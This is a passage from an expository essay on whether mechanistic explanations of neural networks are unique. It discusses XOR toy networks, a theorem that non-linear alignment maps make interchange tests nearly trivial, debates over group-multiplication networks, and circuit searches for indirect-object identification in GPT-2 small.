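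We can distinguish between the duplicate labels by forcing the missing combinations. For example, we could give the next neuron the NAND neuron's activation from the inputs (1, 1) and the NOR neuron's from (0, 0). It should output 1 if the label "OR" is right and 0 if "first input" is right, so at least one label would fail. The count includes both because it only requires labels to be consistent with the network's behavior on ordinary inputs.

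The six groups differ in a less trivial way, because they use different cut-offs between 0 and 1. One neuron in the second hidden layer computes NAND if the cut-off is 0.777 and XOR if it is 0.987. The two readings differ only for the inputs (0, 0), where the activation lies between the cut-offs. Both are true once we include the cut-offs, so they don't conflict. It is better to describe the neuron as having at least three levels of activation, which no two-level logic gate can fully capture.

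Many formulas are also variants of one another. For the same network, the second strategy tested 56 formulas for XOR, and only four passed. With A and B for the inputs, the two shortest were

¬(A ∧ B) ∧ (A ∨ B) and ¬((A ∧ B) ∨ ¬(A ∨ B)).

These two formulas use the same two checks, whether both inputs are on and whether at least one is. They differ only in that one records the opposite answer to each check, and De Morgan's law, a standard rule of logic, turns one into the other. The shared checks matter because giving the same output isn't enough to make two formulas one algorithm, since all 56 formulas do that. The two longer formulas add a step that repeats a check and changes nothing, so the interchange test came close to picking out a single algorithm in this network.

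Deciding when two interpretations are the same is a research problem. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) proposes necessary and sufficient conditions for equivalence, based on how similar the models' internal representations are. Counting interpretations with a definition like this would be more informative about disagreement than counting labels.

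The four formulas had 12 minimal mappings in total, which differ in where they place the computation. The check for at least one active input could be in either of two neurons in the first hidden layer. Each mapping correctly predicts what happens when we swap the activation of the neuron it assigns to the check, so the mappings are compatible unless someone adds that the check happens only there. This resembles the loan refusal, where two sets of facts were each sufficient.

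Méloux and colleagues call the explanations they found incompatible, but those in the cases above are compatible once we state the cut-offs and the neurons involved. Still, more than one explanation meets the criteria, so anyone who finds a circuit that passes needs a further reason to call it "the" circuit.

### The simplest explanation

Méloux and colleagues do not think it is enough to prefer the simplest explanation that passes. Their 159 mappings were already minimal, with no unnecessary neurons left to remove. *How Far Can Observation Take Us?* describes a similar experiment with an XOR network that had two hidden layers of two neurons each. Several circuits were perfect, and some had the same number of connections in different arrangements, so choosing the fewest connections would not have singled out one circuit.

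Simplicity also depends on what we count. With only AND, OR and NOT available, Bob's formula needs four gates and Alice's needs five:

(x₁ ∨ x₂) ∧ ¬(x₁ ∧ x₂) and (x₁ ∧ ¬x₂) ∨ (¬x₁ ∧ x₂).

But the gates in the published list of 24 interpretations include NAND and "one input but not the other". With these, each formula needs three gates, so the advantage disappears.

Even if one explanation is clearly the simplest, it might not describe how the network works. The formula n(n+1)/2, for example, gives the same result as a program that adds the numbers from 1 to n one at a time, but it doesn't describe what the program does. Simplicity makes an explanation convenient, but it is evidence about how a network works only if we have some reason to think that training produces simple mechanisms.

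### Accepting several explanations or tightening the test

One of the two responses Méloux and colleagues suggest is to stop expecting uniqueness where it isn't needed. Someone who wants to predict or control a network may manage with any explanation that works. For example, we could stop the hand-built network from giving 1 for the inputs (0, 1) either by following Bob and setting h₃ to 1, or by following Alice and setting h₂ to 0. But if the purpose is to understand the network, they consider the lack of a unique explanation a problem.

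How serious a problem it is to have several explanations depends on whether we can translate between them. Alice's and Bob's readings follow from the same equation, so knowing both gives a better understanding of the network than knowing one. "OR" and "first input" can't be translated into each other, because they predict different results for an experiment that nobody has done. Prediction and control are stricter demands than they first appear, because they include predicting the effects of interventions like this one.

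The other response is to tighten the criteria. Méloux and colleagues favour stronger tests of cause and effect, or using several criteria at once. One such criterion requires evidence that the parts of the network left out of an explanation do not affect the behaviour.

*Comparing Across Possible Worlds*, a later post in the same series as the XOR replication, reports a test of this kind. The test combined two runs of the network, taking the activations inside a candidate circuit from one run and those outside it from the other. Several candidates tied on whether they were sufficient and necessary for the behaviour. Measuring the effect of the rest of the network separated them, and one set of neurons scored best. But several versions of that circuit, with the same neurons and different connections, still had equal scores.

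Méloux and colleagues also consider that a unique explanation may be unattainable. They compare this with classical mechanics, which has Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations that describe the world in different terms but make the same predictions. For ordinary mechanical systems, though, a mathematical procedure converts one formulation into the other, so this may be a better example of translation than of conflict.

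These results come from networks with two binary inputs, and Méloux and colleagues accept that language models are drastically different. They add that anyone who expects the problem to disappear at larger scales must show why. Scale could reduce the problem or make it worse. Larger networks receive far more varied inputs and perform many tasks, which should rule out labels that fit only because some combination of values never occurs. But they also contain many more possible circuits. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) argues that some of these circuits must produce nearly the same result despite having little overlap, and a small difference will not change a decision that the model makes by a wide margin.

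Early tests on language models have found one sufficient set of components in some cases and more than one in others. He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same behavior, different mechanism*, used interchange interventions on five small models that differed only in their random starting points. In each model, exactly one pair of the 144 attention heads was enough to carry the answer to a grammatical task, though some models needed three heads under a stricter threshold. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, tested every subset of 12 selected neurons on questions that require two facts. Changing all 12 switched the model's preferred answer in 28 cases. In 17 of these, two groups with no neuron in common could each switch the answer alone.

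## A proof that almost any algorithm can be read into a network

Alice's reading of the hand-built XOR network passed every interchange intervention only when a step of her algorithm could correspond to a difference between neurons. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that if the mappings between steps and neurons can be as complicated as we like, a network that solves a task can pass the test for practically any algorithm that solves the same task.

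Their mappings use a function φ that turns a layer's activations into an equally long list of new numbers. It must be reversible, so no two states of the layer get the same list. Each step of the algorithm has its own numbers on the list. To swap a step, we convert the base's and the donor's states into new numbers, copy the step's numbers from the donor to the base, convert the result back into activations, and run the rest of the network. φ can be linear, in which case each new number is a weighted sum of activations, but the theorem allows any reversible function.

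It rests on five assumptions:

1. We could number the possible inputs one after another, as we can with texts and digital images.
2. Different inputs put every layer into different states, so no layer loses information about the input.
3. In every layer, each possible output has some state that leads to it.
4. The network has room for the algorithm's steps in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
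5. The network solves the task.

Sutter and colleagues prove that transformers with random starting weights almost certainly meet the second assumption, if we ignore rounding. The third can fail in language models with large vocabularies, though Sutter and colleagues cite evidence that it rarely does. The fifth limits the theorem to algorithms with the same input-output behaviour as the network.

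### A lookup table that passes every test

The XOR network, which outputs 1 if h₁ + h₂ − 2h₃ is more than 1/2, is small enough to show how the proof works. In its hidden layer, h₃ already combines the two inputs, and only a weighted sum remains after that. Suppose someone claims instead that the hidden layer records whether the first input is on, and that the rest of the network compares this record with the second input and outputs 1 if they differ. This algorithm calculates XOR correctly, but it misdescribes the network.

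No linear mapping can make the claim pass. Suppose we replace a donor whose first input is off with one whose first input is on. Under a linear mapping, this changes the weighted sum by the same amount for every base. But the algorithm requires the output to rise from 0 to 1 if the base's second input is off and to fall from 1 to 0 if it is on, and the same change in the weighted sum cannot do both.

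A non-linear mapping can. We number the inputs (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 0) and (1, 1) from 1 to 4. Let φ turn the hidden state for input 1 into the list 1, 1, 1, the state for input 2 into 2, 2, 2, and so on. The first number on each list stands for the note. If we swap it between two different inputs, we get a mixed list such as 3, 2, 2, which never occurs when the network runs normally. We are therefore free to decide which activations the mixed list stands for, and we choose unused ones that lead to the output we want:

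| Base | Donor | List after the swap | Algorithm's output | Activations we choose | h₁ + h₂ − 2h₃ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 3, 2, 2 | 0 | 0, 0, 1 | −2 |
| 0, 1 | 0, 0 | 1, 2, 2 | 1 | 3, 0, 0 | 3 |
| 0, 0 | 1, 1 | 4, 1, 1 | 1 | 2, 0, 0 | 2 |

Twelve of the 16 pairs of base and donor need an entry like these. In the other four, the base and donor are the same, so the swap changes nothing and the network gives the right answer without one. The completed mapping passes all 16 tests. Sutter and colleagues' proof extends this idea to many layers and infinitely many inputs. Each new number identifies the whole state of its layer, and there are always enough unused activations for the mixed lists.

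According to the explanation, the network compares the note with the second input, but we made that comparison ourselves when we filled in the mapping's table. This makes the theorem the strongest formal support for the view that explanations are interpretations. Many of the interpretations that Méloux and colleagues counted differed only in their labels, but the algorithms covered by the theorem can have quite different steps. Rizzo and colleagues tried to constrain interpretation by requiring it to be testable, but here someone who can choose any mapping can make almost any interpretation pass the test.

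The theorem shows that relative uniqueness is impossible unless the agreed standard limits the mappings. It does not show that incompatible explanations are all true. Many algorithms can each be aligned with the same network by some reversible mapping, but the claim that the network compares its two inputs after the hidden layer is stronger, and it is false of the hand-built network.

### Aligning networks that cannot do the task

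A mapping may exist without anyone being able to find it, so Sutter and colleagues also tried to learn mappings from data. For the non-linear mappings, they trained a reversible neural network as φ. They then measured interchange intervention accuracy on examples they had not used in training.

Their first task was to judge whether two pairs of items both match or both differ. A small network with three hidden layers learned this almost perfectly. One possible algorithm checks each pair separately and then compares the results. With linear mappings, this algorithm's accuracy fell substantially in the third layer, which might suggest that the network had finished checking the pairs by then. With non-linear mappings, accuracy was close to perfect in every layer. Even for an untrained network with random weights, the most complex mapping reached over 80 per cent on this yes-or-no task.

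Another algorithm, which copies the first item and works out the answer from there, stayed near 50 per cent with every kind of mapping. Sutter and colleagues found signs that the network still contained the necessary information, and suspect that their mapping was not powerful enough to use it. The theorem therefore does not guarantee that a given search will succeed.

The second task used Pythia, a family of open language models, in sizes from 31 million to 410 million parameters. Given text such as "Ann and Ben went to the shop. Ben gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Ann". In its one intermediate step, the proposed algorithm records whether the giver was named first or second. It then picks the other person.

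Only the models with 160 million and 410 million parameters learned the task, but non-linear mappings achieved 100 per cent accuracy on untrained models of every size. They also aligned the algorithm with the fully trained models of 31 million and 70 million parameters, though less accurately than with the untrained versions. Sutter and colleagues suggest that late in training, the internal states of these small models become too similar for the mapping to extract the necessary information.

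The untrained models do not meet the theorem's fifth assumption, so the theorem does not guarantee their perfect scores. A likely reason for these scores is that swapping a step between two sentences usually creates a state that the model would not have reached on its own. Training φ can then make this state lead to the right name. Since an untrained model cannot do the task, its perfect score is good evidence that the mapping supplied the missing ability.

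### Rocks, walls and states that did not occur

Philosophers have long debated a similar problem about physical objects. In *Representation and Reality* (1988), Hilary Putnam argued that every ordinary object implements every finite automaton, a machine that moves between a limited number of states by fixed rules. In *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* (1996), David Chalmers illustrates the argument with a rock between 12:00 and 12:07 and a machine that alternates between states A and B. Putnam assumes that the rock is never in exactly the same physical state twice. We can therefore let A stand for its states in the first, third, fifth and seventh minutes, and B for its states in the other three. The rock then goes through the same sequence as the machine, ABABABA. In the early 1990s, John Searle argued in a similar way that his wall could count as running the word processor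 WordStar.

Chalmers replies that a real implementation must also match what the machine would have done in states that did not occur. The rock would have to go from A to B even if its surroundings had been slightly different. If the machine also had rules for states C and D, the rock would have to be able to follow those too. Putnam had matched only one run, the equivalent of an execution trace. Bishop (2002), in *Counterfactuals cannot count*, later defended only the weaker claim that every open physical system implements such a trace over a limited period. This claim still matters for the argument from determinism, because it suggests that one trace, without limits on the mapping, is little evidence of which program produced it.

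Interchange interventions meet much of Chalmers's demand, because they test states that the network would not reach on the base input. The theorem still holds because φ also determines which activations count as those states. In the XOR example, we chose the activations for "the note says on, although the base's first input is off" so that the network would give the right output.

Chalmers noticed a similar gap in his own condition for implementing a program. One program might output 0 for every number, while another checks whether the number is prime and then outputs 0 either way. If we add a dial and a record of all past inputs to the first program, it meets the condition for implementing the second, because each record can stand for whatever state the prime-checker would have reached. Under Sutter and colleagues' second assumption, every layer has a record of this kind, because the layer's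 state identifies the input.

To rule out such cases, Chalmers required separate parts of a computation to correspond to separate physical regions. This requirement still allows a system in which every part records all the others. But with three parts, the records would triple in length at every step. After 100 steps they would be about 5 × 10⁴⁷ times longer, so no real object could work this way. In the theorem, each new number also records the whole layer, but it need not take up more space because a real number can have infinitely many digits. Computers store only finitely many digits. A 16-bit activation can take at most 65,536 values, so the exact construction would fail with more inputs than that, though an approximate one might still do well.

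The theorem also avoids the requirement of separate regions, because φ can spread one step of the algorithm over a whole layer. Chalmers warned that arbitrary mappings of a whole system would remove the structure he wanted to capture. But he also suspected that requiring separate regions was too strict, since a computer with virtual memory can keep the same item in different places at different times. Trained neural networks raise the same difficulty because they often spread information over many neurons.

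A satisfactory rule against false implementations could still leave more than one true one. Chalmers accepts that most physical systems implement more than one computation, and that our purposes can determine which ones we mention. Shagrir argues that the available theories of implementation, including Chalmers's, allow one system to implement several different complex automata at once.

### Implementation without a good explanation

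Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, connect the theorem with this older debate and call it an even stronger triviality argument. They defend causal abstraction, the theory behind interchange interventions. An algorithm H is a causal abstraction of a network L if

τ(Run(Lᵢ)) = Run(H_ω(i)),

where i is an intervention on the network, ω(i) is the matching intervention on the algorithm, and τ translates the network's states into the algorithm's. We should get the same result whether we run the altered network and translate its state, or translate the intervention and run the altered algorithm.

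The theory assumes that explaining something means finding what makes a difference to it, so that we can answer what-if questions about it and, in principle, control it. On this view, even a contrived mapping has explanatory value because it specifies how to control the network. Geiger and colleagues therefore accept that a network implements every algorithm that some mapping aligns with it, but deny that every such algorithm is a good explanation.

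They illustrate this with a circuit for the task with two pairs of items. It works out the final answer from all four items at once and separately records whether the first pair matches, but never uses the record. Under a suitable translation, it implements the algorithm that checks each pair and compares the results. But to make the circuit behave as if the first pair differed, we have to change the unused record and also replace the rule for the final answer with a new rule about the second pair alone, so we supply much of the algorithm ourselves, as in the XOR example.

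Geiger and colleagues think the circuit seems a poor example of the algorithm because we usually want explanations to cover new cases or further learning. If we only want to explain one fixed behaviour of one system at one time, they find it hard to imagine what more we could ask for. This standard is too lenient towards contrived mappings. Even for the XOR network, which has only four inputs, it is wrong to say that the network compares the note with the second input when the mapping makes that comparison. We can reasonably also require that the mapping not carry out a step that the explanation attributes to the network.

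### Reasons to limit the mapping

One way to enforce this demand is to allow only linear mappings. Besides being convenient, this restriction makes sense because the next layer of a network usually begins by taking weighted sums of activations, so it can probably use any information that a linear mapping can find. For the network that compares pairs, researchers found no mapping to whole neurons that worked, but a simple rotation of a layer's activations revealed the algorithm. Geiger and colleagues also knew of no case where researchers had shown that a variable in a pretrained large language model plays its causal role through a non-linear representation.

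Some smaller recurrent networks trained to repeat sequences are exceptions. They store a symbol's identity in the direction of their activations and its position in the size of those activations. A linear mapping cannot fully separate the two, so a rule allowing only linear mappings would exclude a correct explanation. The preference for linear mappings is therefore a generalisation from evidence and may fail for a particular network. It also does not guarantee a single explanation, since Alice's and Bob's readings of the XOR network both pass with linear mappings.

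In the Pythia model with 410 million parameters, the accuracy of linear mappings followed the model's own progress more closely than the accuracy of non-linear mappings did. But linear mappings were sometimes more accurate than the model itself on the task, which Sutter and colleagues take as a sign that a linear mapping may also learn the task.

Another remedy is to allow any mapping but penalise complexity. The same Pythia model began to learn the task only around training step 3,000. A mapping with eight layers gave nearly perfect results throughout, even before training, while mappings with one or two layers became perfect only as training advanced. This is what we would expect if the mapping computes less of the task as the model learns to compute more of it, so a complex mapping is a useful warning that the mapping, rather than the model, may be computing the task.

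It is harder to say how much accuracy an extra layer must add to justify including it. Researchers never settled the same question for probes, which are small models trained to read information from a network's activations. The XOR example is an easy case because its mapping needs a separate entry for every swap it accounts for, so it summarises nothing. But when two mappings are both fairly compact, how much to penalise the extra layer is largely a convention.

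Some penalty still makes sense, because the most accurate algorithm is not always the best explanation. Suppose a network judges pairs correctly except for one input. An algorithm with a special exception for that input matches the network perfectly, but Geiger and colleagues point out that we may still prefer the ordinary algorithm, because it lets us describe the network's answer on that input as a mistake.

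The best-justified requirement is that the mapping hold on new inputs, because a mapping that merely memorises results will fail. But the new inputs must differ in the right way. The mappings for untrained language models did well on new sentences, so ordinary test data would not have exposed them. But when Sutter and colleagues used one set of names for training and another for testing, accuracy was low. The explanation itself gives a reason for choosing this test, since the proposed algorithm depends only on the order of the names, and changing the names should not matter if the algorithm describes the model.

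Geiger and colleagues make a similar point about a child who can compare pairs of shapes and faces. If the child uses the general algorithm and can tell up from down, the child should also be able to compare pairs of arrows. They cite a study in which variables found with linear mappings helped predict how language models would handle unfamiliar versions of a task. A failure is less conclusive, because the researchers may have learned a poor mapping for an algorithm that the model does use.

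The XOR network has no new inputs to try, but we can hold back some of the pairs of base and donor. Bob's mapping, which swaps h₃, correctly predicts the results for those pairs without adjustment. The lookup table gives no prediction for them until someone fills in the missing entries.

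## Networks that multiply group elements: rival explanations put to a stricter test

The lookup table for the XOR network passed every test only because we filled in its entries one by one. A good explanation should let us work out what a network will do without running it on every input. One team turned this idea into a test and applied it to a disagreement about small networks trained on the same task.

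### Rearranging three objects

The task is to combine two rearrangements into one. Three objects in a row have six rearrangements, and we can name each by what it does to the order ABC. BAC swaps the objects in the first two places, and ACB swaps those in the last two. Doing BAC and then ACB turns ABC into BAC and then into BCA, so the product of the two is BCA. This table gives all the products, with the first rearrangement on the left and the second along the top:

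| | ABC | BCA | CAB | BAC | ACB | CBA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **ABC** | ABC | BCA | CAB | BAC | ACB | CBA |
| **BCA** | BCA | CAB | ABC | CBA | BAC | ACB |
| **CAB** | CAB | ABC | BCA | ACB | CBA | BAC |
| **BAC** | BAC | ACB | CBA | ABC | BCA | CAB |
| **ACB** | ACB | CBA | BAC | CAB | ABC | BCA |
| **CBA** | CBA | BAC | ACB | BCA | CAB | ABC |

The six rearrangements form a finite group. The product of any two members is also a member, one member changes nothing, every member has an inverse that undoes it, and (ab)c always equals a(bc). Order can matter: ACB followed by BAC gives CAB, but the reverse order gives BCA.

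The rearrangements of five objects form a larger group, S₅, with 120 members and 14,400 products. The networks in the dispute have one hidden layer. Given x followed by y, they calculate a score for each candidate answer z:

score(z) = bias(z) + Σ uᵢ(z) × ReLU[lᵢ(x) + rᵢ(y)].

Each neuron i has one number for x and one for y. It adds them, and the function ReLU replaces a negative sum with zero. The output weight uᵢ(z) determines how the result affects the score of candidate z, and the network outputs the candidate with the highest score.

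### Matrices or cosets

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, argued that these networks multiply matrices. A representation ρ of a group assigns each member a matrix so that ρ(a)ρ(b) = ρ(ab). For a rearrangement of three objects, the matrix can be a 3 × 3 grid with a 1 wherever the object in the row's place moves to the column's place, and 0 elsewhere. The trace, the sum of the diagonal, counts the objects that stay where they are. To test a candidate c, we do a, then b, then undo c. If c is the right product, every object is back where it started and the trace is 3. Otherwise the trace is 0 or 1. On this account, the network calculates ρ(a)ρ(b) in its hidden layer and then scores each c by the trace of ρ(abc⁻¹).

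Every representation is a combination of basic ones, called irreducible representations. The S₅ network that Chughtai and colleagues studied most closely seemed to use two of these, the sign and standard representations. The sign representation assigns +1 to rearrangements that take an even number of swaps and −1 to the rest. The standard representation assigns each rearrangement a 4 × 4 matrix whose trace is one less than the number of objects that stay in place.

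Four lines of evidence supported this explanation. The traces of these two representations explained 84.8 per cent of the variance in the network's scores. Of 120 possible dimensions, the input and output weights used almost only the 17 that the two representations need. The matrices ρ(ab) could be read off the hidden layer almost exactly. Removing the part of the hidden layer that matched ρ(ab) for the standard representration raised the loss, a measure of error, from about 0.000002 to 7.55, which is worse than guessing, while removing the parts that matched only ρ(a) or ρ(b) made no difference.

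Stander, Yu and colleagues came to a different conclusion in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (2023). A subgroup is a smaller group inside a group, such as the pair ABC and BAC, which both leave the last object in place. Combining every member of a subgroup with one fixed member of the group gives a coset. The cosets of this subgroup sort the six rearrangements either by which object ends up last or by where C ends up, depending on whether the fixed member comes first or second.

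A neuron can use cosets to check where an object goes. Suppose x moves A to place p, and y fills the last place with whatever is in place q. A ends up last exactly when p = q. A neuron that adds p for x and −q for y gets zero in exactly those cases, so if the sum is positive, A is not last. ReLU turns negative sums into zero, but a second neuron with the signs reversed can detect them. With enough such checks on different objects and places, only one rearrangement remains possible.

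Stander and colleagues tested whether each neuron's numbers stayed nearly constant within cosets of subgroups of S₅. In 128 networks trained on S₅ and 100 trained on S₆, over 99.2 per cent of neurons showed some concentration on cosets, most of them very strongly. Removing the neurons that showed none left accuracy unchanged in 126 of the 128 S₅ networks. Neurons that concentrated on the same coset had similar output weights, with an average correlation of about 0.81. The correlation was close to zero for neurons that shared only a family of related subgroups, even though these neurons often used the same representation.

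They found no sign that the networks multiplied matrices, except in the trivial case of the sign representation, whose matrices are single numbers. They also explained the scores another way. In the example with three objects, the trace is the number of objects that ab and c put in the same place, which is also the number of these cosets that ab and c share. Scores that follow the trace are therefore evidence for both explanations.

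Stander and colleagues trained their own networks, using the same design and task as the other team. Strictly speaking, the two teams therefore explained different models, although Stander and colleagues write that both studied the same one. Both teams drew general conclusions about networks of this kind, however, and those conclusions conflict over whether the hidden layer multiplies matrices.

### How the neurons work together

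Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, trained another 100 networks on S₅ and found both patterns in all of them. They concluded that the earlier papers had described individual neurons correctly but had not explained how the neurons combine to give the answer. The first account left out how additions and ReLU could multiply matrices. The second allowed many values for the neurons' numbers and output weights, including some that would give wrong answers.

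Their own account is easier to follow in a network for three objects that we can build by hand. It has nine neurons, one for each combination of an object and a place. Each works like the neuron for A and the last place, with the sum p − q. Whenever a neuron is active, it lowers the score of every candidate that puts its object in its place. For BAC followed by ACB, the scores are:

| Candidate | BCA | BAC | ACB | ABC | CAB | CBA |
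|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0 | −1 | −1 | −2 | −2 | −2 |

The right answer, BCA, scores 0 because p = q for each of its three neurons. Every other pair of inputs gives the same six scores, though for different candidates, because the score depends only on x⁻¹zy⁻¹, which is the identity when z is right.

Both earlier descriptions fit the neurons in this network. The number p is the same for all rearrangements that move A to the same place, so p is constant on cosets. It is also a weighted sum of entries in x's matrix. But the network never multiplies the matrices of x and y, even though its scores correlate at 0.89 with the traces that the first account predicts. Chughtai and colleagues' evidence from the scores is therefore compatible with a network that does no matrix multiplication.

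Wu and colleagues generalise this design. They replace the three places with a set of vectors, called a ρ-set, which each of the representation's matrices only reorders. There is a neuron for every pair of vectors in the set, and all the neurons share one further vector, which replaces the numbering of places. They prove that a single neuron's numbers for x or y have the required form exactly when they fit both earlier descriptions. Their new claims are mainly about how the neurons are related to one another.

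This account also explains a puzzling result from the first paper, in which Chughtai and colleagues found that networks learned the standard representation much more often than another one with matrices of the same size. According to Wu and colleagues, the smallest complete circuit for the standard representation needs 5² = 25 neurons, compared with 10² = 100 for the other.

### A proof instead of an intervention

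Stander and colleagues had also tested their account by altering the networks. For example, if a neuron only has to distinguish zero from non-zero sums, reversing the signs of both its inputs should not hurt the result, but reversing only one should ruin it. The networks behaved as expected. Wu and colleagues then made the same changes to networks that add whole numbers modulo 53, where counting starts again at 0 after 52. Because 53 is prime, this group has no subgroups except itself and the one containing only 0, so these networks cannot be using the coset method.

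| Change to the network | Accuracy on S₅ | Accuracy on addition modulo 53 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.99% | 99.55% |
| Exchange the weights for x and y | 1% | 3.85% |
| Reverse the signs for x only | 0% | 0% |
| Reverse the signs for both | 100% | 99.69% |
| Add noise with an average of +1 | 88% | 49.80% |
| Add noise with an average of −1 | 98% | 83.17% |

Stander and colleagues had counted a drop in loss after replacing ReLU with the absolute value function as evidence for cosets in particular, but the loss dropped in both groups. The experiments could have refuted the coset account, but passing them supported it only weakly because networks that worked differently passed too. A result, like agreement between explanation methods, is stronger evidence for an explanation when it would be unlikely if the explanation were wrong.

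Wu and colleagues therefore used compact proofs, which measure how much an explanation helps to prove about a network's accuracy. The proof works as follows:

1. Use the explanation to build an idealised network that follows it exactly.
2. Calculate the margin by which the idealised network prefers the right answer to every wrong one.
3. Calculate a limit on how far the real network's scores can differ from the idealised ones.
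4. Count the input pairs for which the margin is larger than this limit. The real network must be right on all of them.

A bad explanation can weaken the proof's guarantee but cannot make it false. In the hand-built network, the right answer always scores at least 1 higher than any other. If a trained network followed the same design, and its small irregularities could change that lead by at most 0.4, it would be right for all 36 pairs, and we would have to check the lead for only one pair. If the irregularities could change the lead by 1.5, the proof would guarantee nothing, even if the network were always right.

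The alternative is brute force, which means running the network on every pair. It gives the exact accuracy but takes no advantage of how the network works. An explanation is better, on this standard, if it gives a strong guarantee with a short proof, which Wu and colleagues measured by the time a computer takes to check it. The results for their 100 networks were:

| Basis of the proof | Average guaranteed accuracy | Average time |
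|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 100% | 2.20 seconds |
| Cosets | 0% | Not given |
| ρ-sets | 50.4% | 0.75 seconds |

The average for ρ-sets combines two very different groups of networks. In 55 of the 100 networks, the neurons fitted the account, and the guarantee averaged 91.7 per cent. The rest added almost nothing to the overall average. Across all 100 networks, 45 had a guarantee of at least 95 per cent. Wu and colleagues give no separate figure for the representation account, which does not explain what ReLU does, but they report that they could not get a useful guarantee from the earlier explanations alone.

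The times in the table cover only checking the proof. Finding the right labels for the neurons takes extra work. Wu and colleagues repeated an unreliable step of that search several times for each network and kept the labels that gave the best guarantee. The guarantee is still valid, but the explanation saves less work overall than the table suggests.

### What the stricter standard leaves open

This case gives some support to relative uniqueness. Two accounts that seemed to conflict each described part of the same mechanism, and applying a stricter standard showed what was missing. The standard can also be justified regardless of which account it favors. For example, the lookup table for the XOR network would get no credit under it, because checking an entry for every case takes as long as brute force.

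But researchers had to choose this standard, and applying it requires further choices. Brute force gives a stronger guarantee and ρ-sets give a faster one, so researchers have to decide how much accuracy to give up for a shorter proof. They also have to decide what to prove. Wu and colleagues could not get meaningful limits on the loss, which depends on how confident the network is as well as on whether it is right. Their account may therefore explain why the right answer gets the highest score, but not how large its lead is.

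A weak guarantee is also poor evidence against an explanation. Turning an informal account into a proof requires judgement, and Wu and colleagues acknowledge that some of the pessimistic assumptions in their coset proof may have been unnecessary. The coset account's guarantee of 0 per cent shows that the account was too incomplete for this proof, but its observations may still be true. A strong guarantee doesn't rule out another explanation with an equally short proof, so measuring proof length can still end in a tie, although it is more precise than asking which explanation is simplest.

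Each of the 45 networks that did not fit is a separate model and could still have one correct explanation. In some, the vector that the neurons should share differed from neuron to neuron, and in others, some of the required pairs of vectors were missing. The proportion that did not fit was 48 per cent for the rearrangements of four objects and 78 per cent for A₅, the even rearrangements of five. These figures count against the idea that one account explains every network trained on the task.

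Later work has moved towards general rules for such disputes. Mahale's *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) reports that Lan and colleagues called for auditing standards because two papers had reached conflicting conclusions and a third had found both partly correct. Sun and Toneva say the field still has no precise notion of a valid interpretation.

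## A circuit in GPT-2 searched for thousands of times

The teams that disagreed about group multiplication had each trained their own networks. A published language model avoids this complication because everyone can study the same weights. Researchers who compare methods for finding circuits often use GPT-2 small, a 2019 model from OpenAI with 12 layers, each with 12 attention heads.

Their usual test is a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", which the model should continue with "Mary", the indirect object. Sutter and colleagues' sentence about Ann and Ben is an example of the same task.

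### How the model picks the name

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, found that GPT-2 small preferred the right name to the wrong one in 99.3 per cent of 100,000 such sentences. Three steps are enough to do this:

1. Find all the names so far: Mary, John, John.
2. Discard any name that occurs more than once.
3. Output the name that remains.

They concluded that the model carries out these steps with a circuit of 26 attention heads. At the second "John", some heads detect that the name has occurred before. Others carry this information to the end of the sentence, where it makes another group, the name movers, attend less to "John". The name movers then attend mostly to "Mary" and copy it to the output.

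To find the circuit, Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the output. They replaced the signal a head sent along one route with the signal it sent for a similar sentence about three unrelated people. If this reduced the model's preference for "Mary" over "John", the route mattered. They then kept the 26 heads and replaced the output of each of the others with an average. The difference between the two names' scores was still 87 per cent as large as in the full model.

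If the model uses repetition to rule out John, as the explanation claims, repeating Mary's name should cause mistakes. Adding a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" raised the share of wrong answers from 0.7 to 23 per cent, while another mention of John lowered it to 0.4 per cent. This is good evidence that the model relies on repetition, but it reveals little about which heads are involved.

### The heads that take over

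When Wang and colleagues removed all the name movers at once, the difference between the scores fell by only 5 per cent because other heads took over. The researchers picked out the eight most influential of these and called them backup name movers. They suspect that these heads result from dropout, a training technique that switches off random parts of a network and so favours redundancy.

Whether the backup heads belong in the explanation depends on the question. In the intact model, the name movers are mostly responsible for producing "Mary". The backup heads explain why the model would still produce "Mary" without the name movers. Similarly, the loan program stops after checking income, but the employment check it never reaches would also have led to a refusal. The distinction is less clear in GPT-2, because four of the eight backup heads already behaved much like name movers before the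 removal.

A circuit can match the model's normal performance and still leave out its backup heads. Wang and colleagues tested for completeness by removing the same heads from the circuit and from the full model, then checking whether the two still performed alike. They did when the heads were a random selection or a whole group. But when the researchers searched for the worst case, they found sets of heads whose removal made the two differ by 87 per cent of the original score difference, so the circuit was still missing something the model could use.

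### Two circuits with 96 connections in common

*All Circuits Lead to Rome* looked directly for alternative circuits. Its search learns which connections between a network's components to keep and penalises any connection that an earlier circuit used. In GPT-2 small, it found one circuit with 1,158 connections and another with 1,289. The two shared only 96 connections, or 4.1 per cent of all those in either circuit, but each chose the right name every time when everything outside it was set to zero. Twenty searches without the penalty found circuits that together used 6,560 different connections, of which only 20 appeared in every circuit.

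This is strong evidence that many small parts of GPT-2 can do the task alone, but weaker evidence that the intact model contains many independent mechanisms. Removing the first circuit leaves about 93 per cent of the second in place, yet accuracy falls to 46 per cent, no better than guessing between the two names. The 96 shared connections may be disproportionately important, or the rest of the network may interfere with what is left of the second circuit.

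The paper also found a circuit with three connections that was right 86.7 per cent of the time. The connections lead from the input through an early processing layer to a single attention head, then to the output. Wang and colleagues had found that this head lowers the scores of names it attends to. With its other inputs set to zero, the head may attend evenly to the whole sentence. That would lower John's score more than Mary's because "John" occurs twice. If so, the circuit gets the right answer by a shortcut that shows little about how the full model does it. Cutting the head's connection to the output in the full model left accuracy at 99.8 per cent.

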